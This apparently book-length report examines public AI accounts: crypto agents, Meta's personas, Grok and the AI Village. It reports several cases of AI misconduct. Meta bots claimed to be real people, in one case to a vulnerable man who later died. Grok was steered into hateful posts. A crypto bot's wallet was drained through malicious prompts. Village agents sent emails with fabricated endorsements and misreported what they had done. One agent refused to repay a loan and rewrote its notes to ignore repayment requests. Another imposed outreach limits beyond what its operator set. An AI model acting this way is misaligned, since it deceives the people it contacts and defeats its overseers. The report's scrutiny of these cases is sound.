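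No comparable study of AI agents' posts seems to exist. The closest is a report, summarised by Khemani, on one week of aixbt's posts. It found real price jumps, especially for AI tokens worth less than $100 million, but most tokens returned to normal trading within hours. The most notable exception was PIPPIN, which rose over 600% after a post on 9 January 2025. But its founder had recently announced a new framework, and the post drew attention to his work, so it is hard to say how much of the rise aixbt caused.

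According to a tracker cited by BeInCrypto, 48% of aixbt's picks rose and the average return was 19%. With fewer than half rising, a few large gains probably account for most of that average. One token that rises 600% adds six percentage points to the average of a hundred picks. The figures also lack a market comparison. The combined value of agent tokens grew by roughly 9% a week in the last quarter of 2024, so a random pick might also have done well, although part of that growth came from newly created tokens.

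Even a proper event study could attribute the effects of someone else's manipulation to an agent. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 memecoins that had more than doubled in price over a three-month study and found evidence of manipulation in 82.6% of them. One common method was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to fake demand. If someone does this just after an agent's post, the price data will make the agent look persuasive.

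### Who wrote the post and who moved the money

A public ledger records when money moved, but not who controlled a wallet or wrote a post. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent projects in detail and found that only three actively traded with pooled funds. Four had public wallet addresses, and even for those the researchers could not establish whether software had made the trades or a person had signed them.

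Aixbt's posts raise the same problem. Khemani was 99% sure that its replies were autonomous, because it published logs of how it produced them and no team could plausibly type 2,000 a day in one voice. It also made a typical language-model mistake, answering a football question with information that was a year out of date. The replies were therefore probably delegated on the four-step scale. The hourly posts, which were the ones that could move prices, had no logs, and a person could have written and scheduled them. Even if the model wrote every word, its developers chose the information it received, and a project could have paid them to include more about its coin.

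If the ledger showed that a wallet repeatedly bought tokens a few minutes before aixbt mentioned them, somebody probably knew about the mentions in advance. This evidence would be indirect, because identifying the buyer would take other evidence, and an outsider who had worked out which accounts aixbt followed might make the same purchases.

Theft is just as hard to attribute. In March 2025 about 55 ETH, worth roughly $100,000, left a wallet belonging to aixbt. The account's maintainer said that someone had broken into its dashboard and used malicious prompts to trigger the transfer, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The ledger would look the same if the agent had sent the money unprompted or a dishonest insider had sent it. In any of these cases, nobody could reverse the payment, because blockchain payments are final (Wu, 2026, *Where AI meets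 blockchain*).

Regulators have so far made more progress on classifying tokens than on deciding who is responsible for the agents that promote them. Wu reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued joint guidance in March 2026 that sets out five categories of token. Existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but Wu considers the question unresolved for agents that anonymous developers run on decentralised infrastructure. Promotion may still be illegal when it is automated. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) tested a trading agent that could also write potentially misleading social media posts, and kept the whole feed offline to avoid "inadvertently committing securities fraud".

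Private lawsuits have addressed autonomy more directly. Holders of ai16z and Zerebro tokens sued over false advertising, among other things, and in both cases alleged that the AI they had paid for was partly or wholly fake. GOAT's buyers had not minded the news that a human approved the bot's posts, but Ayrey had never hidden it.

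## Accounts that companies run in an AI's name: Meta's personas, Grok and others

Ayrey and the founders of the crypto agents depended on a platform they did not own, and X could have suspended Truth Terminal at any time. Some AI accounts face no such outside check, because the company that owns the platform also created and runs the account. The main examples are Meta's characters on Facebook and Instagram, and Grok, a chatbot that answers questions in public threads on X. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and is also X's parent. A user usually has to write to Grok or Meta's characters first, so they have less freedom than an OpenClaw agent, which starts up on its own and looks for something to do.

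### Meta's characters, from launch to removal

In September 2023 Meta announced 28 AI characters that people could message on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta wrote in *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) that it wanted these chats to feel like "talking to familiar people", so celebrities played some of the characters. Tom Brady appeared as Bru, a "wisecracking sports debater", and Kendall Jenner as Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". The characters also had profiles on Instagram and Facebook. Meta presented them as entertainment. It also planned to let creators build AI versions of themselves, which they would have to approve and directly control.

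A celebrity who lends a face to a character does not choose what the character says. By early October, Sternlicht (2023) had reported in *Meta's AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D'Amelio and Tom Brady* that the characters disparaged products and sponsors that the real celebrities worked with.

Few people took to the characters. Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles* reports that most of them ended in the summer of 2024. Slashdot's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*, a summary of a 404 Media article, says that the profiles stopped posting in April 2024. That can't be true of all of them, because Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Already Polluting Instagram and Facebook With Slop* quotes a post from 25 June by a character called Carter. The post had 13 likes and 2 comments on Instagram,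 and 192 likes and 112 comments on Facebook, where many of the comments were spam or phishing.

In late December 2024, Connor Hayes, a Meta vice-president, told the Financial Times that he expected AIs to exist on the company's platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do", with their own profile pictures and posts. According to Common Dreams' *'Genuinely Weird' and 'WTF'*, the article described a wider push into AI products, partly to retain young users. Readers looked for such accounts and found the ones left over from 2023.

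The most notorious was Liv, whose bio read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) reports that Liv told the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah that its makers were "10 white men, 1 white woman, and 1 Asian male". Another character, Grandpa Brian, told Morrow that he was a retired Black entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938, and that his makers had based him on interviews with 100 retirees, arranged through a New York charity. When questioned, he admitted that the charity did not exist.

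Liv's answer is very weak evidence about Meta's staff, though many people took it as a leak. A language model can't observe the people who built it. Unless Meta put a list of the team into its training text or instructions, the model had to produce something plausible. Brian, for example, claimed to have been on Instagram since 2020, three years before the launch. When Morrow asked whether Meta had created him for profit, he agreed, and he soon compared his methods to those of cult leaders. The answers seem to have followed the direction of the questions. The screenshots do prove that the characters told users false stories about themselves, which was the main complaint against them.

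Meta could reply that it had labeled the personas as AI. Liv's profile said "AI managed by Meta", and the pictures of Liv's "children" had small watermarks marking them as AI-generated. Critics did not think this excused Meta for inventing a Black mother to talk to people about her identity.

Meta deleted the accounts on 3 January 2025. Its spokesperson, Liz Sweeney, said a bug had prevented users from blocking them. Inside Telecom's *Meta Shuts Down AI-Powered Instagram, Facebook Profiles* also quotes her as saying that "these accounts were managed by humans", which is a little surprising because the public knew them as AI users. Meta has not explained how staff and the model divided the work. Perhaps staff chose and published the posts while the model answered private messages. In that case, the posts were at the approved or even the written step of the four-step scale, and only the chats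 were delegated.

### Private chats and the leaked rules

Users could still make their own characters with Meta's AI Studio, and Inside Telecom lists "loyal bestie" and "attentive listener" among the suggested templates. In July 2025 Business Insider reported, based on leaked contractor documents, that Meta was training such bots to message users first. Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages. A bot could send one within 14 days of a conversation if the user had written at least five messages, and it would stop if the user did not reply. This is a modest form of the scheduled wake-up, used to restart a conversation.

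The following month Horwitz published the most damaging evidence about the characters in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Reuters, 2025). He had obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable. Under these rules, a bot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (quoted in Bellan, *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, 2025). Bots could also give false information if they added a disclaimer.

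This document is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's remarks about its makers, because Meta confirmed that it was genuine. According to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*, Meta told Reuters that the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that it had removed them. But Meta removed them only after Horwitz had asked about them, and the document records approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, so any error was at least an institutional one. The document can't establish how often bots behaved this way. It states that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" output, so it marks the outer limit of what Meta tolerated.

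A second Reuters article that day reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive difficulties after a stroke. He had been chatting on Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a later version of the character that Kendall Jenner had played. The bot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to meet it and died of his injuries. The chat opened with a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the bot's first few texts had pushed it off the screen. Reuters also found nothing in the leaked standards to stop bots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet.

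His family gave Reuters the chat log, so there is good evidence of what the bot wrote. It is harder to say what caused his death, since the fall was an accident and he was already confused at times. Still, the log supports the critics' narrower point that a label does little for a reader who can't see it or has forgotten it, especially when the character keeps denying what the label says.

Critics had worried about dependence from the start. The headline of *Parents and therapists worried about teen social media addiction* (Sternlicht, 2023) called the celebrity bots "exactly what you would design to keep kids hooked". After the Reuters report, Senator Edward Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* cited a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions at least once. That figure covers all companies' companions and includes teenagers who tried one out of curiosity, so it shows how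 many Meta's choices might affect but not how many came to depend on a bot.

In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. The suspension did not cover adults. Meta is still interested in AI accounts in general, since it reportedly bought Moltbook later that year.

### How instructions changed Grok

Grok launched in November 2023 and has answered in X's public threads since March 2025. A user tags @grok under a post, often asking "is this true?", and Grok's public reply appears beneath it. The user chooses the topic and timing. Grok posts too many replies for xAI's staff to read them all beforehand, so the staff influence them through training and the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every question, much like a persona file.

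In 2025, changes to these instructions repeatedly altered what Grok told people. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the main episodes. In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it display its reasoning. This revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had added the line, said that Musk was not involved, and reversed the change.

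On 14 May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt but did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts and prevent staff from changing them without review, and that it set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock. Around the same time Grok also expressed doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit caused this.

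According to Grok, the May instruction required it to accept the genocide story as real even when a question was unrelated. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly calls Grok unreliable, but Grok's account is somewhat better evidence than Liv's. A system prompt is part of the text the model reads, so the model can copy it out, whereas Liv would have had no comparable source for a staff list. However, the model may also invent an instruction that would explain its behaviour. An employee's confirmation settled the matter in February, but no employee confirmed the wording of the May instruction.

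The worst episode began over the July holiday weekend, when xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote that people with certain Jewish surnames kept appearing in extreme leftist activism. xAI took Grok offline. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI later gave a different and more detailed explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. Staff then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they blamed, one of which was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". To be engaging, by xAI's account, Grok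 matched the tone of the thread it was in, and some threads were hateful.

This explanation is convenient for xAI because it attributes the posts to an accident rather than to the deliberate change a few days earlier. But The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* lends it some support. It reports that on 15 July xAI restored a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers, which would have been reckless if its engineers believed that this line had caused the posts. Either way, a few sentences of English had produced the posts, and nobody outside the company could have seen that the old instructions were back.

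The apology also appeared on the @grok account. The account posted several messages on the evening of 8 July, one of which attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", although Grok 3's replacement was not released until the next day. The model may have written that message, and a person almost certainly wrote the long apology, but both appeared under the same name. Readers can't assume that the AI wrote everything on a company's AI account.

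### How far the owner can steer it

When Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WBUR (2025). Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's.

The New York Times tested whether such anecdotes reflected a pattern. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the developer interface, using the system prompts that xAI had applied on different dates. This is close to replacing an agent's persona file. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version without the public bot's instructions gave much more neutral answers. The instructions clearly affected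 the answers, but xAI had poor control over the direction of the change. Headlines about a systematic push to the right omit the roughly one-third of answers that moved left.

The model sometimes went further than its instructions required. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes how Grok 4, when users asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with its owner and searched X for his opinions. xAI added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". Since then, Grok has at times openly criticised Musk. Landymore's *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (2026) reports that in November 2026 it publicly rebuked him for associating with a Nazi on X. One such reply does not show that Musk has stopped steering the model, because its instructions may not have covered that question.

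### What researchers have measured

Grok's replies are public, so researchers know far more about them than about Meta's private chats. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million, or roughly 100,000 a day. A faulty instruction that stays live for 16 hours could therefore affect tens of thousands of replies.

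Most of those replies reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the first three months. Grok typically answered in under three minutes, and the median reply had 44 views and no likes. About 77% of users in the sample had tagged it only once. Grok served mostly as a public reference service, though a few replies, such as the ones about Hitler, spread very widely.

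In an early version of the study, Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers on 54.5% of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers matched one another on 64%. A later version, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), used 188 posts and reported figures of 57.9% and 59.3%. The margin of error for a sample that size is about seven points either way, so the remaining gap could easily be chance. The 57.9% doesn't measure how often Grok was correct, since the professionals often disagreed about what the correct answer was.

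Grok does worse when news is moving fast. A Digital Forensic Research Lab study, reported in Chopra's *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (2025), found that Grok's fact-checks during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran were inaccurate and contradicted each other. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the 2026 war Grok missed some manipulated images but in other cases answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

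Wack and Warren also noted that Grok can confirm that a post is true, which X's Community Notes can't. These notes, which volunteers write and rate, appear on a post only if they call it misleading. In a sample of requests from January and February 2026, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true, so about half of the users who doubted a post seem to have doubted something accurate. These are Grok's own verdicts, but when the researchers had Perplexity check a sample, it agreed with about four in five. A bigger worry is that only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to "reports", so readers had to trust Grok and whoever had last edited its prompt.

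### When the operator owns the platform

An independent operator has to persuade a platform to carry an agent's posts. Meta and xAI decide how prominently to show their own AI accounts, write the rules for those accounts, and can earn money from the time people spend on them. If Dana's agent Wren annoyed people, Instagram could restrict it without losing anything. With Liv, Meta would have had to enforce its rules against itself. Users could not even block Liv, because the block button, which was also Meta's software, did not work.

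There is no sign that Meta used its control of the feed to push the characters. If it did, the 13 likes suggest that this had little effect. Willison (2025) quotes Jason Koebler of 404 Media, who called their output "utterly bland and at times offensive content" and thought that users had rejected it. Meta's critics have tended to argue both that nobody wanted the characters and that the characters were dangerously attractive. These complaints are more compatible than they seem, because the first concerns public posts, which people scrolled past, and the second concerns private chats, in which a character responds to one person and remembers the conversation.

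Ownership may also change who is legally responsible. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling content is in a different position from one that produces it. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. According to Masnick and Bode, police have arrested some of the users, victims have sued xAI, and xAI has sued a user. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports a further suit, from December, against Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, which alleges that they ignored warnings from staff. xAI holds the person who typed the request responsible, while the plaintiffs blame the company that built the bot, ran it and published the result.

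### A newsletter for a retired model

Anthropic also runs a public outlet in an AI's name, but on a platform it does not own. After retiring its model Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, it gave the model a Substack newsletter, Claude's Corner. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* traces the idea to a "retirement interview", in which staff asked the model about its preferences. The model expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" in a setting other than answering users. Staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed.

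The plan was for weekly essays over at least three months. Staff read each essay and post it by hand without editing it, and Anthropic says it sets a high bar for vetoing any. The essays count as approved on the four-step scale, like Truth Terminal's posts. The choice of topic is harder to place because Anthropic planned to try different prompts, some minimal and others with past essays, news or company updates, and each would steer the model towards different subjects.

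The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* is sceptical, as its headline shows. Anthropic's defence is that nobody knows whether models have interests that matter morally, and that acting on their stated preferences takes little effort. It concedes that interview answers can depend on the context and on how far the model trusts the company. A different interviewer might have heard a different request, or none. Anthropic also says that Opus 3 does not speak for the company, whereas xAI used @grok to issue its own apology. Readers see only the essays that passed review. To judge how much the staff shape the newsletter, they would need the prompt for each essay and the number of drafts and vetoes.

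## The AI Village: agents given public goals and internet access

Anthropic's staff read each of Opus 3's essays before posting it. For most of 2025, nobody reviewed what the agents in the AI Village wrote before it went out. In the Village, models from several companies pursue goals on the open internet. Sage, an American nonprofit that publishes the website AI Digest, has run it every weekday since April 2025. Its agents have raised money for charity, sold T-shirts, started newsletters and emailed strangers. Sage publishes the group chat, the agents' notes to themselves and much of their reasoning, so outsiders can often trace a message back to its origin.

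### How the Village works

Every agent has its own computer, a Google account with email, and access to the group chat. Co-creator Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents run in the usual loop and see a new screenshot after each action, such as a click. After about 40 actions, an agent writes down what to remember and starts a new session with only its notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. Sage's standing instructions describe the agent's situation and tools but apparently give it no personality.

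Sage announces a goal in the chat, usually on a Monday, and sends perhaps one to four more messages that week. At first, viewers could write in the chat too. They helped stuck agents get moving again, sent agents on errands and sometimes trolled them. Binksmith writes that viewers had this access until August 2025, but his colleague Shoshannah Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that it ended midway through a merchandise contest that finished in July.

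Most of the dates and hours for 2025 below come from AI Digest's timeline.

| Campaign | Running time | Agents | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity drive, April to May 2025 | 66 hours over 38 days | Four at a time, at first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 | Viewers in the chat |
| Reducing poverty, October 2025 | 46 hours | About ten; four Claude models wrote most of the emails | Chat closed, no review of emails |
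| Daily puzzle game, November 2025 | 44 hours in the first 11 days | About ten | Chat closed, no review of emails |
| Acts of kindness, December 2025 | 4 to 5 hours a day | About ten | Chat closed, no review of emails |
| Charity drive, April 2026 | About 4 hours a day | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two late arrivals | Chat closed, staff approval for contacting strangers, tips from a supporter |
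| Separate goals, July to November 2026 | 8 hours a day by August | 27 by August | Staff approval for contacting strangers |

### Two charity drives

In April 2025, Sage told four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. They picked Helen Keller International, later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors, and raised $1,984. According to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, the best response came from a Twitter parody by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which mosquito executives panicked about donations to prevent malaria. But the agents struggled with email. Several typed the subject into the address field, and o1 hardly ever managed to send a message.

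A year later Sage repeated the exercise with newer models, which raised $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders. They worked much more competently and, according to AI Digest's log, made 29 campaign pages, two videos and two games.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall in donations mainly to the audience. The people watching the agents had been the main donors in 2025, but a year later they were less excited. They could no longer chat with the agents, and an AI fundraiser was less novel because many people by then used agents at work.

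The agents also promoted the drive mostly to other AIs, as they had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village and kept doing so. On ClawPrint, a blogging platform for agents that had 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village from outside, adds in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents worried that humans would not trust an AI with money. They adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians" and put more work into receipts and verification than into finding donors. Sage's rules against contacting strangers also made donors harder to find.

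The fall from $1,984 to $510 is weak evidence about the models, because the audience, the rules and the charity changed along with them. The 2026 agents also had human help. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, reported broken links, and complained that the campaign's thank-you generator "feels kinda like your lying", because the agents had not written the notes.

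During the 2026 fundraising drive, the agents found a figure of $232 on a page by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and mistook it for the previous year's total. They had raised about $300 and were already celebrating a new record when Binksmith told them the real total, which was more than eight times the $232 figure.

Tekofsky calls the Village "a field experiment" and compares it to anthropology in a real village. Social scientists usually reserve "field experiment" for studies that assign conditions at random in a natural setting, which Sage does not do, so Kozobarich's "field site" is more accurate. Tekofsky's review of 2025 describes the project as "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Sage usually runs one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, and the agents constantly influence one another. It also can't rerun events such as the first charity drive by AI agents. The logs are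 therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but not of how often they would do it. To learn whether spectators were responsible for the 2025 results, Sage would have to run several drives with the same models and open the chat to spectators in a randomly chosen half.

### Three hundred emails and two refusals

In October 2025 the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that screened people's eligibility for benefits, and four Claude agents began emailing charities about it. In November, when the goal was to create a popular puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky estimates in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that they tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained false claims. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

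Accounts that say the agents "sent" 300 emails to charities and journalists repeat an early version of Tekofsky's article, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The article now reads "attempted to send". The difference is easy to miss in an agent's own records, because its mailbox lists a message as sent even if the address was made up.

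Only one charity answered, Heifer International, and it declined. (AI Digest's timeline, which a model wrote, wrongly reports no responses at all.) The logs show how this refusal turned into an endorsement:

1. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each received a refusal, from different representatives of Heifer. Kozobarich, who mentions a single reply, thinks it was probably automated.
2. Opus 4.1 understood its refusal. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "engaged with our outreach" and must therefore have reviewed the tool.
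3. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof".
4. Opus 4.1 wrote this claim into its memory beside its own note of the refusal. Both then appeared in every prompt it received.
5. The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a senior director had tested the tool, and Haiku 4.5 that Heifer had fully adopted it. Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

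Kozobarich blames the agents' memory. When an agent shortens its notes, it tends to keep the conclusion and drop the doubts, and other agents then build on that conclusion. This would explain the behaviour of agents that had only Sonnet 4.5's version, but not that of Opus 4.1, which still had the refusal in its notes. Tekofsky suggests "doublethink", meaning the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing, though this describes the behaviour more than it explains it.

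The puzzle-game emails suggest another cause. No agent had started a false rumour this time, and most of the Claude agents began accurately, but after five to ten emails they too were making things up. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up, and Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations" had deployed it. Sonnet 3.7 included testimonials and user numbers, and its reasoning contained only the note "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Promotional emails usually include such claims, so a model may well write them whether or not it has the facts. If so, the chat and the shared memories explain why all the agents named Heifer, but the agents would probably have exaggerated something anyway.

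Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the reasoning behind these emails. Her team later searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning from across 2025 and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did, such as a fake web address. A model can also fabricate without announcing it, so 64 is a minimum. (Whether a false claim without such an announcement is a lie is a question for a later section.)

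Sage chose the goals, but the agents decided to use email, picked the recipients and wrote the text. The emails therefore count as "delegated" on the four-step scale. Sage discovered the false claims only afterwards.

### A thank-you email on Christmas Day

The best-known message from the Village was a thank-you to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the most widely used way of encoding text on the internet. For Christmas 2025, Sage told the agents to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It wrote to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum before writing to Pike. No one complained that the message to Pike contained false claims.

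Willison reconstructed the next six minutes from the logs. Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It typed the recipient, subject and text in separate sessions, clicked "Send", and checked that the number of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. The email praised Pike's work over several paragraphs, was signed with the model's name, and included a notice that the sender was an AI system.

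On Bluesky, Pike condemned the AI industry for its spending and its damage to the planet, then wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He particularly resented that one of the industry's machines had thanked him for striving for simpler software.

Willison's criticism was about consent. Sage had let its agents take up the time of people who had nothing to do with the experiment, and no human had reviewed the messages first. He thought Tekofsky's November article had missed this by focusing on errors. In his view, only a human should decide to approach a stranger. He also objected to the signature, because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the project. The case shows that consent and disclosure are separate issues, since Pike could see that an AI had written to him and was still not placated.

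Binksmith replied that the email had probably wasted very little time. That is fair for a single message, but the burden on well-known people would grow quickly if many others ran similar projects. He also conceded that Sage should have acted earlier, when the agents began emailing charities. Sage then told the agents, in their standing prompt and in a message, not to send unsolicited emails. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* reports that Binksmith still defended observing the agents as "generally valuable and important".

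In April 2026 Sage added a tool that agents use to request approval before they contact people or post on sites meant for humans. Staff approve a request only if they expect the message to be of substantial value to the recipient, because the agents had tended to overestimate how valuable their messages would be. Replies and messages to outside AIs need no approval. The safeguard still depends on the agents following their prompt, which tells them to ask and to accept a refusal. Willison had at first wanted Sage to cut off the agents' email accounts, but he realised an agent with a browser could open another one.

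### Claude, GPT and Gemini as speakers

The emails offer the most direct comparison between companies' models. The Claude agents attempted hundreds, while GPT-5 sent only seven, which included similar false claims about Heifer and other invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky named it the most honest agent in the Village so far. Seven emails may be too few to judge, since most of the Claude agents started making false claims about the puzzle game only after five to ten. But GPT-5 had already made false claims within seven, so Gemini's better record is probably not just a result of sending so few emails.

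The Claude models did best on social media. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attracted hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 got barely ten a year later. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. OpenAI's models did not attract much of an audience, although AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers* found that they led on every measure of style it tried, with GPT-4o the most cheerful and o3 using the richest vocabulary.

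When OpenAI's o3 lacked information, it made up a plausible placeholder and then forgot that it had done so. It once invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, and the other agents agreed that the list existed and wasted more than eight hours on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote honest emails, but it could also mislead readers. For two weeks it believed it was trapped, when it was only misclicking, and it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Someone who read only the plea could not have known about the misclicks.

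These differences may reflect the agents' dispositions, especially as Sage did not write their characters, but an agent's memory can also produce a lasting habit. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded one supposed software bug after another, which primed it to see its next misclick as a bug. A copy without those records might have behaved differently. Sage ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in different software for four months and noticed no major difference, but it was comparing the copies' competence, not what they told the public.

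Newer models from the same companies also behave differently. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models imposed stricter limits on their own outreach than Sage had. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone, although its goal was to reach out to other agents. During the 2026 charity drive, Claude Opus 4.7 published a series of corrections to its posts, including one headed "Third retraction in four days. Same failure mode".

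### How human forums received them

Reddit banned o1 during the first charity drive and later banned o3, according to AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*. By the last day of that drive, the agents could no longer use either of their Twitter accounts. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong and found that its writing did not pass as human.

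On the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members discuss how to do the most good with their money, the agents posted under bot labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) opened its appeal by naming its model, the Village and its operator. It recommended Doctors Without Borders on the basis of "EA-aligned analysis" but cited none, although the forum's readers take a particular interest in such analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) then posted two progress reports, the first of $65 from two donors and the second of $115 from three. In one, it thanked everyone who had "upvoted", but both posts had negative scores, apparently −8 and −4.

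Members may have disliked the bots, the repeated appeals for money or the thin argument, and the score doesn't show which. A few strong votes can also produce a score that low. Posting the same text under a human name would help isolate the effect of the label, though it would deceive the forum's members.

### Separate goals and an unpaid loan

In July 2026 Sage began a long round in which different agents had different tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was to spend until early November building relationships with agents outside the Village. According to AI Digest's page on the model, it scored its own work and reported posting seven technical comments on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that none had appeared, whereas in the Heifer case other agents had repeated a false claim. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for itself fell from 98 to about 30. It later withdrew an outreach email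 that Sage had already approved, because it noticed an exaggerated claim in it.

In August the agents again shared a badly mistaken interpretation of events. Claude Opus 4.6 was betting on Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money called mana on future events. AI Digest reports that another user had lent the agent 5,000 mana. It bet on the tennis player Jannik Sinner and later realised that it had imagined two of his Grand Slam titles. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer called floomf2653, uses the recordings to reconstruct what followed.

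On the morning of 6 August, a day before the loan was due, Opus 4.6 was considering selling its bets at a loss to repay it. Early that afternoon, somebody broke into its account and sent most of its mana away. Users kept asking for repayment, and GLM-5.2, which was assigned to look after the other agents' well-being, warned the chat of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Half an hour later, Opus 4.6 edited its notes to itself, changing an instruction to ignore spam to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it said it would not repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount.

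The viewer blames GLM-5.2's warning for much of this, and the timing fits. Opus 4.6 also gave a simpler reason: repaying would "gut my balance" and contradict its goal. An agent told to maximise a balance already has a motive to keep borrowed money, so the warning may only have given it a respectable excuse. A rerun without GLM-5.2 would help show whether the warning or the goal mattered more.

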